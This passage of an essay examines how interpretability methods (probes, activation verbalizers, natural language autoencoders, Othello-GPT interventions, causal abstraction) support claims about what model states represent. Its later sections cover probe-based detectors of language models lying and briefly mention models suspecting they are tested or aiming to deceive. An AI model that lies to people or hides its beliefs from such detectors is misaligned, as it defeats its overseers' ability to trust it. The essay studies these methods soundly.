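A probe might predict the correct answer by adding the two numbers itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at the fifth of the model's 26 layers. Probes there could identify each digit of the two numbers with an accuracy of 88% to 100%, but probes could not predict the correct answer well until much later layers. If a probe needed only the digits in order to add, it should have succeeded early on. This is good evidence that the probes were not simply adding the digits, but it is not conclusive, because intermediate layers could put the digits into a form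 that is easier for a probe to add. Sun and colleagues' own, modest interpretation is that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result that the model does not fully use.

Probes recovered both the right answer and the model's answer from the same activations, each with an accuracy above 90%, in a set where the two answers disagreed half the time. These scores don't establish that the model "knew" the right answer when it gave a wrong one. If accuracy determined what a state represents, this state would represent the same sum as, say, both 800-odd and 700-odd. The scores are compatible with two possibilities. Different directions in the activations may carry a calculated result and a planned output, with only the planned output affecting the next token. Or neither may be a separate state that the model uses.

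The practical value of the probes is easier to establish. Comparing the two predictions, or training a probe directly to spot errors, identified the model's mistakes with more than 90% accuracy. Probes fitted to plain sums also worked on the steps of word problems, with around 85% accuracy. When Sun and colleagues prompted the model to redo the steps the probes flagged, it corrected up to 11.8% of the real errors. An error detector can be useful even if no one knows what the state represents.

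### Scoring descriptions in words

Newer methods describe internal states in sentences, so researchers don't have to choose one label in advance. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used an early version to label single neurons in GPT-2. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that a person or a model reads the passages that most activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. The label's score depends on how well it predicts the neuron's activity on other text.

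The OpenAI team pointed out that this can't distinguish a label for what the neuron does from a label for something correlated with it. In the earlier set of 1,000 pictures, "horse or cow at night" would have scored higher than "horse". Researchers have since applied the same procedure to sparse autoencoders, networks that break each activation vector into a few directions from a large learned collection. An autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the activations from those directions, so the readable names are added afterwards and need a separate test.

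Other tools put an activation into a language model and have the model describe it. Patchscopes inserts the activation into a prompt for an ordinary model. Other methods first train the model that interprets the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines one such tool, an activation oracle, as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study that answers questions about that model's activations. Because nobody has an independent list of what an activation contains, researchers usually grade these tools on questions whose answers follow from the text that the model under study was processing.

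That makes high scores easy to misread. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two such tools on facts in six categories, including the currency of a country and the sport of an athlete. They then gave the same reader model the text and the question without the activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

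| Reader | Trained to read activations | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. With activations from every token, answers based only on this reconstruction were about as good as the trained reader's for most categories. When the reader had learned facts that the model under study had not, it tended to answer from what it had learned. Like a strong probe, the reader can supply the answer itself, and it can also draw on what it learned from a large part of the internet.

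However, reconstructing the text can't account for every success. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word. When the text was the same, the reader still produced a different answer for each version, so the answers must have depended on something other than the text.

### Rebuilding the activation

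The tool in that last experiment was a natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation vector h into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The main score is the fraction of variance explained,

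1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always returns the average. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score compares one vector with another. It never compares the description with what it describes, although it needs no labels and so seems to avoid the difficulty with "living" and "small". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the objective requires the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They get readable English by first training both models on summaries of the text, and by penalising the describing model if it moves too far from that starting point.

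Šekrst and Geld base their objection on the fact that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a postcode can identify a street to anyone with the right directory without describing the houses on it.

There is evidence that the descriptions are more than arbitrary codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. A private code between the two models would probably have stopped working after these changes. Deleting individual true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. On tests with known answers, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

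But reconstruction and truth are only loosely linked. The descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

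*How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a description "implausible" if, for example, it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. It doesn't call the description false, because the true content of the activation is unknown.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several abilities over 500 rounds of training on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. All of them improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at conveying the period in which a book was written and the method behind a mathematical answer. One possible reason is that repeating the original text word for word would also allow good reconstruction, so training may displace information that matters more to an investigator.

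In the same study, Qwen was better at identifying a book's period, or an essay writer's native language, from the descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions made information in the text easier for Qwen to extract, rather than revealing information found only inside the model. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so the information was already there, as the data-processing inequality requires.

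One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests checks descriptions against Qwen's behavior rather than the text. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A judge then had to determine from the description alone whether this had happened. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and the changes that improved most of the other scores did not help. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark, in which case a better reader could not find it.

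## Testing whether the system uses what a state carries

A good probe score leaves open whether the later layers use the information, and finding out takes an intervention, as in the gorilla experiment. Harding works out what such an experiment must look like if it is to support a claim about representation. The starting point is three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept:

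- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding offers these, each with a test, as building blocks that supporters of different theories can adapt, rather than as a new theory or a strict definition.

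### From criteria to experiments

To test whether activations carry information about a property, researchers look for a probe that predicts the property from them with an average loss below some threshold on new inputs. The bound on the loss then implies that the activations carry at least a certain number of bits about the property.

To test for use, a researcher removes the information and checks whether performance drops. It is not obvious what removing it means, because a single activation vector is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. Harding therefore measures the information by how certain a probe is. Suppose a probe gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 for some photograph, so that the entropy of its prediction is 0.29 bits. If a change to the activations brings the probability down to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit, and for this probe the information is gone. In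 symbols, a change a ablates the property if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for the probe g, and for every other probe that might resemble the network's own way of decoding the activations h.

The drop in performance also has to be the kind that losing the removed information would cause. Harding gives an example, credited to an anonymous referee, in which a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the researcher has removed the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, its performance is worse, but this is not evidence that it was using grammatical number.

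To test for misrepresentation, a researcher takes an input that the system gets wrong and changes the state so that the probes' predictions move towards the true label. In the animal classifier, the researcher could change the middle layer's activations for the cow at night until the probes no longer predict "horse". If the final answer then changes from "horse" to "cow", the state misrepresented the animal, according to Harding's test. In what Harding calls a modify intervention, researchers move the predictions towards a false label and check whether the output changes to match.

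### Why one probe is not enough

Researchers know every weight in the later layers, but that does not tell them how those layers use information about horses. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers' unknown decoding, and a single probe could easily be a poor stand-in. Suppose two activations both track horses, and the probe relies on the first while the later layers rely on the second. Changing the first would make the probe fail but leave the classifier's answer unchanged, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the information.

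This is why the change has to defeat every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. A plausible stand-in might be linear, no larger than necessary, and unable to succeed by memorising, which control tasks can check. Nobody can train all such probes, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

The opposite mistake is to change other information as well. In another of Harding's examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the two verbs become about equally likely. But the same change might have damaged the model's information about which noun is the subject, and that alone could explain the result. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions after the change.

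Existing methods only partly meet these standards. One popular technique fits a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe can decode the property. Nonlinear probes can still succeed, though, and the deleted directions may have carried other properties too. Researchers also have to decide which other properties to check. Harding recommends checking many, since each extra probe takes little compute. Harding also recommends comparing the effect of a change with the effects of random changes of the same size.

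### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs are on the board from the start, so a game can be recorded as a list of up to 60 squares that might begin F5, D6, C3.

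Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million such lists, generated by a program that picked legal moves at random. The model, Othello-GPT, was given no board and no rules. On new games, its top next-move prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the team trained another version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On a test set that included those games, this version's predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time.

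The team then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, with one hidden layer, misclassified as few as 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25%.

A sceptic could still argue that the probe, not the network, computes the board position. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how the probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out the position itself. The poor results on the untrained network count against this, though training the network might have made the list of moves easier to recover.

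So Li and colleagues intervened. Suppose a white disc is on E6. They changed the activations x step by step according to

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss if the correct answer is a board with a black disc on E6, and α is the size of the step. This is gradient descent applied to the activations, with all the weights left alone. They repeated the change in several successive layers, because later layers also draw on information from before the change. In one example, a probe on the next layer showed the disc back in its original colour.

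They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, taking as many predictions as there were legal moves. They counted an error for each illegal move predicted and each legal move left out. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered position, and the model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

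This is close to one of Harding's modify interventions, although it relied on a single probe. It also partly checks that other features stayed the same, since disturbing other squares would often have changed which moves the model predicted. It shows how the model could misrepresent a position: after the change, the activations fit a board that differs from the real one, and the model predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. But the researchers created this mismatch, so a more natural test would take one of the model's own rare illegal predictions and see whether correcting a square in the activations made the prediction legal.

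### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello-GPT has to predict both players' moves. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colors on even-numbered moves. Nanda concludes that the model keeps track of whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe fitted only to odd-numbered moves was nearly perfect on them and worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves once Nanda reversed its output.

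Some algebra shows why the earlier linear probes had failed. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is then black exactly when m × t = +1. Suppose the activations carry m and t along separate directions. From these, a linear probe can compute only something of the form am + bt + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. There are two ways for a disc to be black, which require

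a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0

and adding these gives k > 0. The two ways for it to be white require

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0

which gives k < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy both. A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty, and Nanda guesses that the original one combined the two features in this way. If so, the sceptic was partly right, because the probe was doing some of the work.

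Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically. They used a much simpler intervention, adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The table compares the probes by accuracy in the best layer and average number of errors after changing a disc's colour. Without any intervention, the average was 2.72 errors.

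| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 0.10 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

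A state in Othello-GPT might represent that a disc is black, or that it is "mine", meaning that it belongs to the player about to move. Researchers have found an accurate probe and a successful intervention for each. When black is about to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning one of "yours" into one of "mine", so an edit in a single position can't favour either description. Researchers can tell them apart by adding the same "mine" direction when white is about to move. The model then treats the disc as white, so the direction corresponds to ownership rather than colour.

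The rules of the game support this too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* points out that finding a legal move requires knowing only which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Swapping the colour of every disc and whose turn it is would not change the legal moves. The model's task depends on colour only through ownership, so "mine" is the better answer if the content must be something the system uses.

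Nanda and colleagues conclude that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white seem the obvious labels to a person watching the game. They also doubt that there is always a fact about which label is natural. Suppose a network that models gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law.

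Some alternative interpretations of the "mine" direction are harder to exclude. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also tracks which discs the last move flipped. These discs always belong to the opponent of the player about to move, so "just flipped" and "yours" are correlated. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the model's predictions moved most of the way towards those for a board on which the disc had the other colour, with 0.49 errors instead of 1.69. Either the model uses this feature separately, or the two directions overlap. The two features do not always occur together, though, since most of the opponent's discs were not flipped on the last move.

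For every disc placed during a game, the disc is "mine" exactly when the player about to move was the last to place or flip it. No legal game can separate these two features, and anything that changes the model's predictions through one also does so through the other. The model also predicted the right moves for boards that no game could reach, which slightly supports "mine" because those boards have no possible history. But someone could reply that the activations then described an impossible history, just as sentences can describe an impossible crime.

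The experiments also leave it unclear how much the model depends on the board state. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the model got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could recover the whole position. Changing the board state still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. So the model seems to use the board state but also to have some shortcut for crowded boards. Ablating a state that such a system uses might lower performance only slightly, because another route does the same job.

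### Matching a whole algorithm

The Othello experiments change one square at a time and use the rules of the game to predict the result. Causal abstraction extends this method to whole algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from research on animals and children. The system receives two pairs of items and must determine whether both pairs show the same relation. For two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, the answer is "yes", because the items in each pair match. For a diamond and a square followed by two smiling faces, the answer is "no", because only the items in the second pair match.

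A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the items in the first pair are the same and 0 if they differ, and B₂ is the corresponding value for the second pair. The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. A network could solve the task in other ways, so correct answers do not show that anything in it plays the role of B₂.

To find out, researchers can swap states between inputs. They run the network on two diamonds and two smiling faces, then on an input whose second pair is a smiling face and a frowning one. They copy the activations they believe correspond to B₂ from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, this changes B₂ from 1 to 0 and the answer from "yes" to "no", so the network's answer should change too. The share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. The general requirement is

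τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to one into changes to the other. In other words, the effects of a change must be the same whether we follow them in the network and then translate, or translate first and follow them in the algorithm.

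Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network in which two units together correspond to B₁. If the first pair of inputs is x₁ and x₂, the units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both are zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂. Trained networks seldom have such a simple structure. In earlier experiments with a network trained on the task, researchers found no grouping of units that matched the algorithm, but after rotating the activation space they found groups of directions that did.

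On this account, the activations matched with B₂ represent that two faces have the same expression, because they play the same part in the network as B₂ does in the algorithm. The argument assumes that the inputs stand for faces and the output for an answer, and on that basis explains what the intermediate states represent.

The result of such a test also depends heavily on which translations we allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be as complex as we like. They also trained flexible translations for language models with random weights. On a task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, these translations reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although the models could not do the task. The problem of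 the over-powerful probe can therefore also arise in experiments that intervene. As the models were trained, simpler translations became sufficient, which suggests that a translation's complexity is informative even when its accuracy is not.

The result is relevant to Othello-GPT, where a disc was changed either by many steps of gradient descent through a nonlinear probe or by adding one fixed vector. Both methods led to about equally few errors, but the fixed vector is better evidence about the model. It gives the researcher much less freedom, so the structure is less likely to come from the method itself.

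Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived translation shows, in a minimal sense, that a network implements an algorithm, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. If a child has really learned the algorithm for shapes and faces, it should also work for arrows that point up or down, and a good translation should help us predict this. They cite evidence that variables found with linear translations help predict how models behave on variants of a task.

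### Error as a near fit

Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of different faces, which puts it into the state it normally enters for matching faces. It then gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the two faces as the same. But a second algorithm, identical except that it treats this pair as a match, would fit the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the state does not misrepresent the faces.

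This is the disjunction problem for algorithms. If the best-fitting algorithm always determined the content, networks could not misrepresent anything. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some algorithms over others that may fit better. One possible ground they suggest for this preference is that the wider system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, as in Buckner's theory. Another is that the simpler algorithm might be a better guide to what the network will do in new cases.

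The appeal to prediction works well for isolated mistakes. Adding a special clause for one pair of faces makes an algorithm almost no better at predicting the system's answers to new inputs, and a long list of such clauses would only record past mistakes. The appeal works less well for the cow in the farmer's field, because the classifier's state responds to cows at night in general. An algorithm with a variable for "horse or cow at night" would predict the classifier's answers to new photographs better than one with a variable for "horse". The classifier also has no tendency to correct itself, because its weights are fixed. The only remaining reason to prefer "horse" is that it is simpler, and it is unclear why a shorter description should make the state wrong about the cow.

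### Is misrepresentation needed at all?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions overlap with Harding's first two criteria, but Yetman objects to the rest of Harding's account on two points.

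One objection is that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two places in the city. If we say only that the map represents the streets for one journey, we leave out most of what it helps explain. The objection is fair as a point about theory, but in practice evidence for the general claim has to come from particular tasks, and a network might use a state for one task and ignore it in another. Researchers can repeat Harding's tests on many tasks, and the wider the range of tasks on which a state passes, the more it resembles the map.

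Yetman also objects that misrepresentation does not explain failure. Someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a map that is correct only about highways will work well for someone who drives only on highways. Since the correctness of a representation does not determine whether behaviour succeeds, Yetman sees no reason to include misrepresentation among the criteria.

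The best reply is that the criterion requires only that a state can be wrong. The map with the bad side streets easily meets this requirement, and Yetman assumes it can misrepresent when describing it as incorrect. On Harding's account, when a system interacts with an incorrect state "in the usual way", the state leads it to treat the input as having a property the input lacks. This typically, but not always, makes performance worse. The qualification "in the usual way" also covers the upside-down map.

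But Yetman's example exposes a weakness in Harding's test. The test counts a state as misrepresenting a property only if correcting it improves the output. Correcting the side streets would not help a driver who stays on the highways, so the test would miss the error. We can keep the criterion and treat the test as detecting only errors that matter to the task.

Ramsey's firing pin also gives a reason to keep the criterion. The pin carries information about the trigger, plays a causal role in the gun, and enables it to fire reliably when someone pulls the trigger. It arguably meets all four of Yetman's conditions, yet many people hesitate to call it a representation. The criterion at least helps explain why, because it is unclear what it would mean for the pin to be wrong about the trigger rather than just broken.

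### Rival contents and rival tasks

Testing for use rules out information that a probe could read but no later layer responds to, such as the brightness of one corner of a photograph. It can also count against some rival accounts of what a state represents. If strengthening the classifier's middle state raises the probability of "horse" and of nothing else, the later layers treat the cow as a horse, which is what Harding means by an incorrect representation. This is some reason to think the state represents "horse" rather than "horse or cow at night".

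A state that represents horse-like outlines would raise the probability of the answer "horse" just as much as one that represents horses, because outlines are good evidence of horses. This effect is therefore no reason to prefer "horse" to "horse-like outline" as what the state represents. Harding suggests testing correlated properties on inputs that have one but not the other, and a photograph of a wooden rocking horse has the outline without being of a horse. Suppose the state is active for this photograph, the classifier answers "horse", and switching the state off removes the mistake. Either the state wrongly represented a horse, or it correctly represented the outline and the later layers produced the wrong answer from it. Both interpretations predict all of these results. Harding accepts that when two properties are so closely correlated that researchers cannot change one without the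 other, it may be indeterminate which of them a state represents.

Harding's tests also need a standard for whether an output has become better or worse. Harding deliberately stipulates the task that supplies this standard, so that researchers can run the tests without first solving the grounding problem. But the choice of task can determine the result. Suppose that, after Poland's imagined change of capital, a researcher alters a language model's activations so that it answers "Kraków" instead of "Warsaw". If the task is to name the capital, the output has improved, and the original state misrepresented Poland. But the output has become worse if the task is to predict what people write, and the test then detects no error. Researchers cannot establish which task is the model's by altering its activations.

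## Whether accuracy-based methods presuppose what a state is about

To run Harding's tests, a researcher has to choose a task, and to fit a probe, a researcher has to choose a label. The label needs no defence if the probe is only a tool for sorting photographs. It does need one if the researcher goes on to say how often the network's own state is right, because that claim may take for granted what it should establish. The argument runs:

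1. A probe's score is the share of cases in which the probe's reading of a state matches a label.
2. The researcher chose the label.
3. A state's own accuracy is the degree to which its target is as its content says.
4. So the score measures the state's accuracy only if the state is about what the label names.
5. So anyone who treats the score as the state's accuracy has already assumed an answer to the question of what the state is about.

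The third step relies on accuracy being defined in terms of representation. The problem is with what people conclude from probe scores, not with probes themselves, and it is clearest when a score is mediocre.

### A probe that is right 70% of the time

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "horse" to one activation in the middle of the animal classifier and tests it on 1,000 new photographs, half of which show horses. The probe classifies 700 correctly. Half of the 1,000 photographs show green pasture, and the activation is high for exactly those.

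| Photographs | Number | Probe's reading | Right about "horse"? | Right about "pasture"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a pasture | 350 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Horse elsewhere | 150 | No | No | Yes |
| No horse, in a pasture | 150 | Yes | No | Yes |
| No horse, elsewhere | 350 | No | Yes | Yes |

A state that matches the horse labels on 70% of 1,000 photographs gets the same score whatever it represents. It may represent horses and be wrong about 300 photographs, or it may represent green pasture and be right about all 1,000. If no later layer uses the state, it may represent nothing and so have no accuracy.

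How a developer should improve the classifier depends on which of these is true. If the state is a poor horse detector, training on more pictures of horses in stables and on beaches might improve it. If it is a good pasture detector, the developer should leave it alone and examine how much weight later layers give to the scenery. If no later layer uses the state, changing it will not improve the classifier.

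A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* adds a complication: a method can misread a state that is itself in order. A feature found with a sparse autoencoder might respond to both cats and raccoons because the network confuses them, or only because of how the autoencoder's own training works. Suppose the classifier's state does represent horses and is right with probability a, while the probe reads it correctly with probability r. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the probe matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

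score = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

A score of 0.70 can come from a state that is always right and a probe that misreads it 30% of the time, or from a state that is right 90% of the time and a probe that misreads it 25% of the time. Even someone who is sure the state is about horses can't treat 0.70 as the state's accuracy without knowing how often the probe misreads it.

A higher score would not solve the problem, because the state that also fired for cows at night matched the label "horse" 95% of the time but matched a rival label every time.

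### What probing and causal tracing take for granted

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects methods like probing with psychosemantics, the philosophical study of what mental states mean and what gives them that meaning. Most theories in this field rely on information, use, or both, and Chalmers finds the same ideas in these methods.

Probing relies on the information that units carry. If researchers can predict "cat" from some units, they take this as a sign that the units represent cats. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on how the model uses its activations. In the best-known study, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which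 brought the answer back. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer brought it back, which suggested that this layer was crucial to representing the fact.

Researchers can also edit that layer so that the model answers "Rome". The edited model advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so Chalmers doubts that the method has found a robust representation of where the tower is. Chalmers also reports that few philosophers expect information or use alone to give a complete theory. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, and use often leaves open which of several contents a state has.

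So a researcher with a probe may be assuming both that this particular state is about horses and that correlations settle what any state is about. More photographs can test the first assumption, and the table already counts against it, because every horse that the state missed was outside a pasture. But further probing would only produce more correlations, so it can't test the second. Even with a better probe, for instance, Millikan and Neander could still disagree about whether a pasture detector that training kept because of horses means "horse", and the probe would not settle who was right.

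### Claiming only that the label is predictable

A researcher can avoid both assumptions by claiming less. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies a view from educational testing to tests of machine learning models. On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. Researchers gather evidence for and against the conditions that an interpretation depends on, then limit the interpretation to what the evidence supports.

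On the modest interpretation, the probe shows that a simple formula can predict "horse" from this activation for about 70% of photographs like these. This interpretation assumes nothing about the activation's content, and it can be useful, as the detector of addition errors was.

However, the 300 mismatches are then only failures of prediction, and they give no reason to say that anything in the classifier mistook a field for a horse. Researchers often want to say more. Williams and colleagues recall that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who fitted probes to true and false sentences, described their aim as extracting a model's "internal belief". Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

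A lie is a mismatch between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes, so detecting one requires a way to establish the belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) therefore starts by defining a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently in its usual role as a helpful assistant, when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers identify this belief by sampling five answers to each question. They then have the model play a character who contradicts the facts and check whether probes can still recover the default belief.

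They discard every question that the assistant usually answers falsely, because they want cases where the model demonstrably knows the fact it is contradicting. This suits their purpose, but among the remaining questions, "true" and "believed by the model" apply to exactly the same answers, so a probe for truth and a probe for belief would get the same score. Only questions that the model consistently gets wrong could distinguish the two, and those have been discarded.

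### Charity

Some philosophers would say that accuracy is a good guide to content, because having beliefs at all requires being mostly right. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how we could work out from scratch what another person believes and means. Lewis, whom Chalmers quotes, imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and then having to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson imagined an interpreter whose only evidence was behaviour.

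Both thought this was impossible without a principle of charity. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, Davidson held that we must start by assuming that people's beliefs are largely true, because otherwise we couldn't make sense of them. If a speaker of an unknown language utters the same sentence whenever it starts to rain, we take it to mean that it is raining, not that it is dry. We assume the speaker is right about easy questions like this one, which connect their words with the world, but not about monetary policy or quantum computing.

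If this is right, a label's fit with a state is part of what makes the label correct, so a researcher who looks for the best-fitting label is not begging the question.

But charity can't simply mean preferring whichever label makes a state right most often, since "horse or cow at night" would again be the best label. Lewis's version does better because it says we should also ascribe the mistakes we would have made ourselves, given the same evidence and training. Someone who had seen cows only by daylight might take one for a horse in the dark, so on Lewis's principle the classifier's state can mean "horse" and be wrong about the farmer's cow. The same principle counts against "horse" as the content of the 70% state, because few people would mistake an empty field for a horse.

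Davidson and Lewis were also interpreting whole people. An interpreter who has misunderstood one sentence will usually find that the misreading conflicts with their interpretation of others. A researcher who studies a single activation has no such check unless they also study many other states and what the network does with them.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein turn charity into one part of a practical test. They propose four criteria for saying that a state in a language model works like a belief, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

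- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another, and they stay the same when researchers rephrase a sentence or combine it with others.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities, plants and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to determine its output.

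They require accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models perform so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, since developers could train a model on only falsehoods. But establishing what a model should have concluded from training data that covers most of the internet is much harder than checking whether a claim such as "Paris is in France" is true.

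Accuracy is not enough to show that a state represents truth, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where truth usually coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. The probes that failed on sentences containing "not" had probably picked up a property of this kind.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The difficulty is that truth is not the only coherent property. Take any consistent imaginary world, such as one where Sydney is the capital of Australia. Let v(A) be 1 if the sentence A is true in that world and 0 if it is false. Then

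v(not A) = 1 − v(A)

for every sentence, and v("A and B") is 1 exactly when v(A) and v(B) both are. A probe that read off v would be perfectly coherent and wrong about Australia.

The case for uniformity is mostly practical. A probe that works in every domain would let researchers find out what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. Weak evidence suggests that models lack a state that is uniform across domains. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true sentences from false ones can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

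Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with an imaginary model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the state seems to have guided the advice. Testing for use is harder with beliefs than with grammar, because a belief's effects depend on what the system is trying to do, and a model that aimed to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs.

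### Finding beliefs that are false

Herrmann and Levinstein treat true beliefs as a pragmatic starting point. They suggest that once researchers have a reliable method for identifying true beliefs, they can extend it to cases where a model is systematically wrong. That extension looks harder than they suggest.

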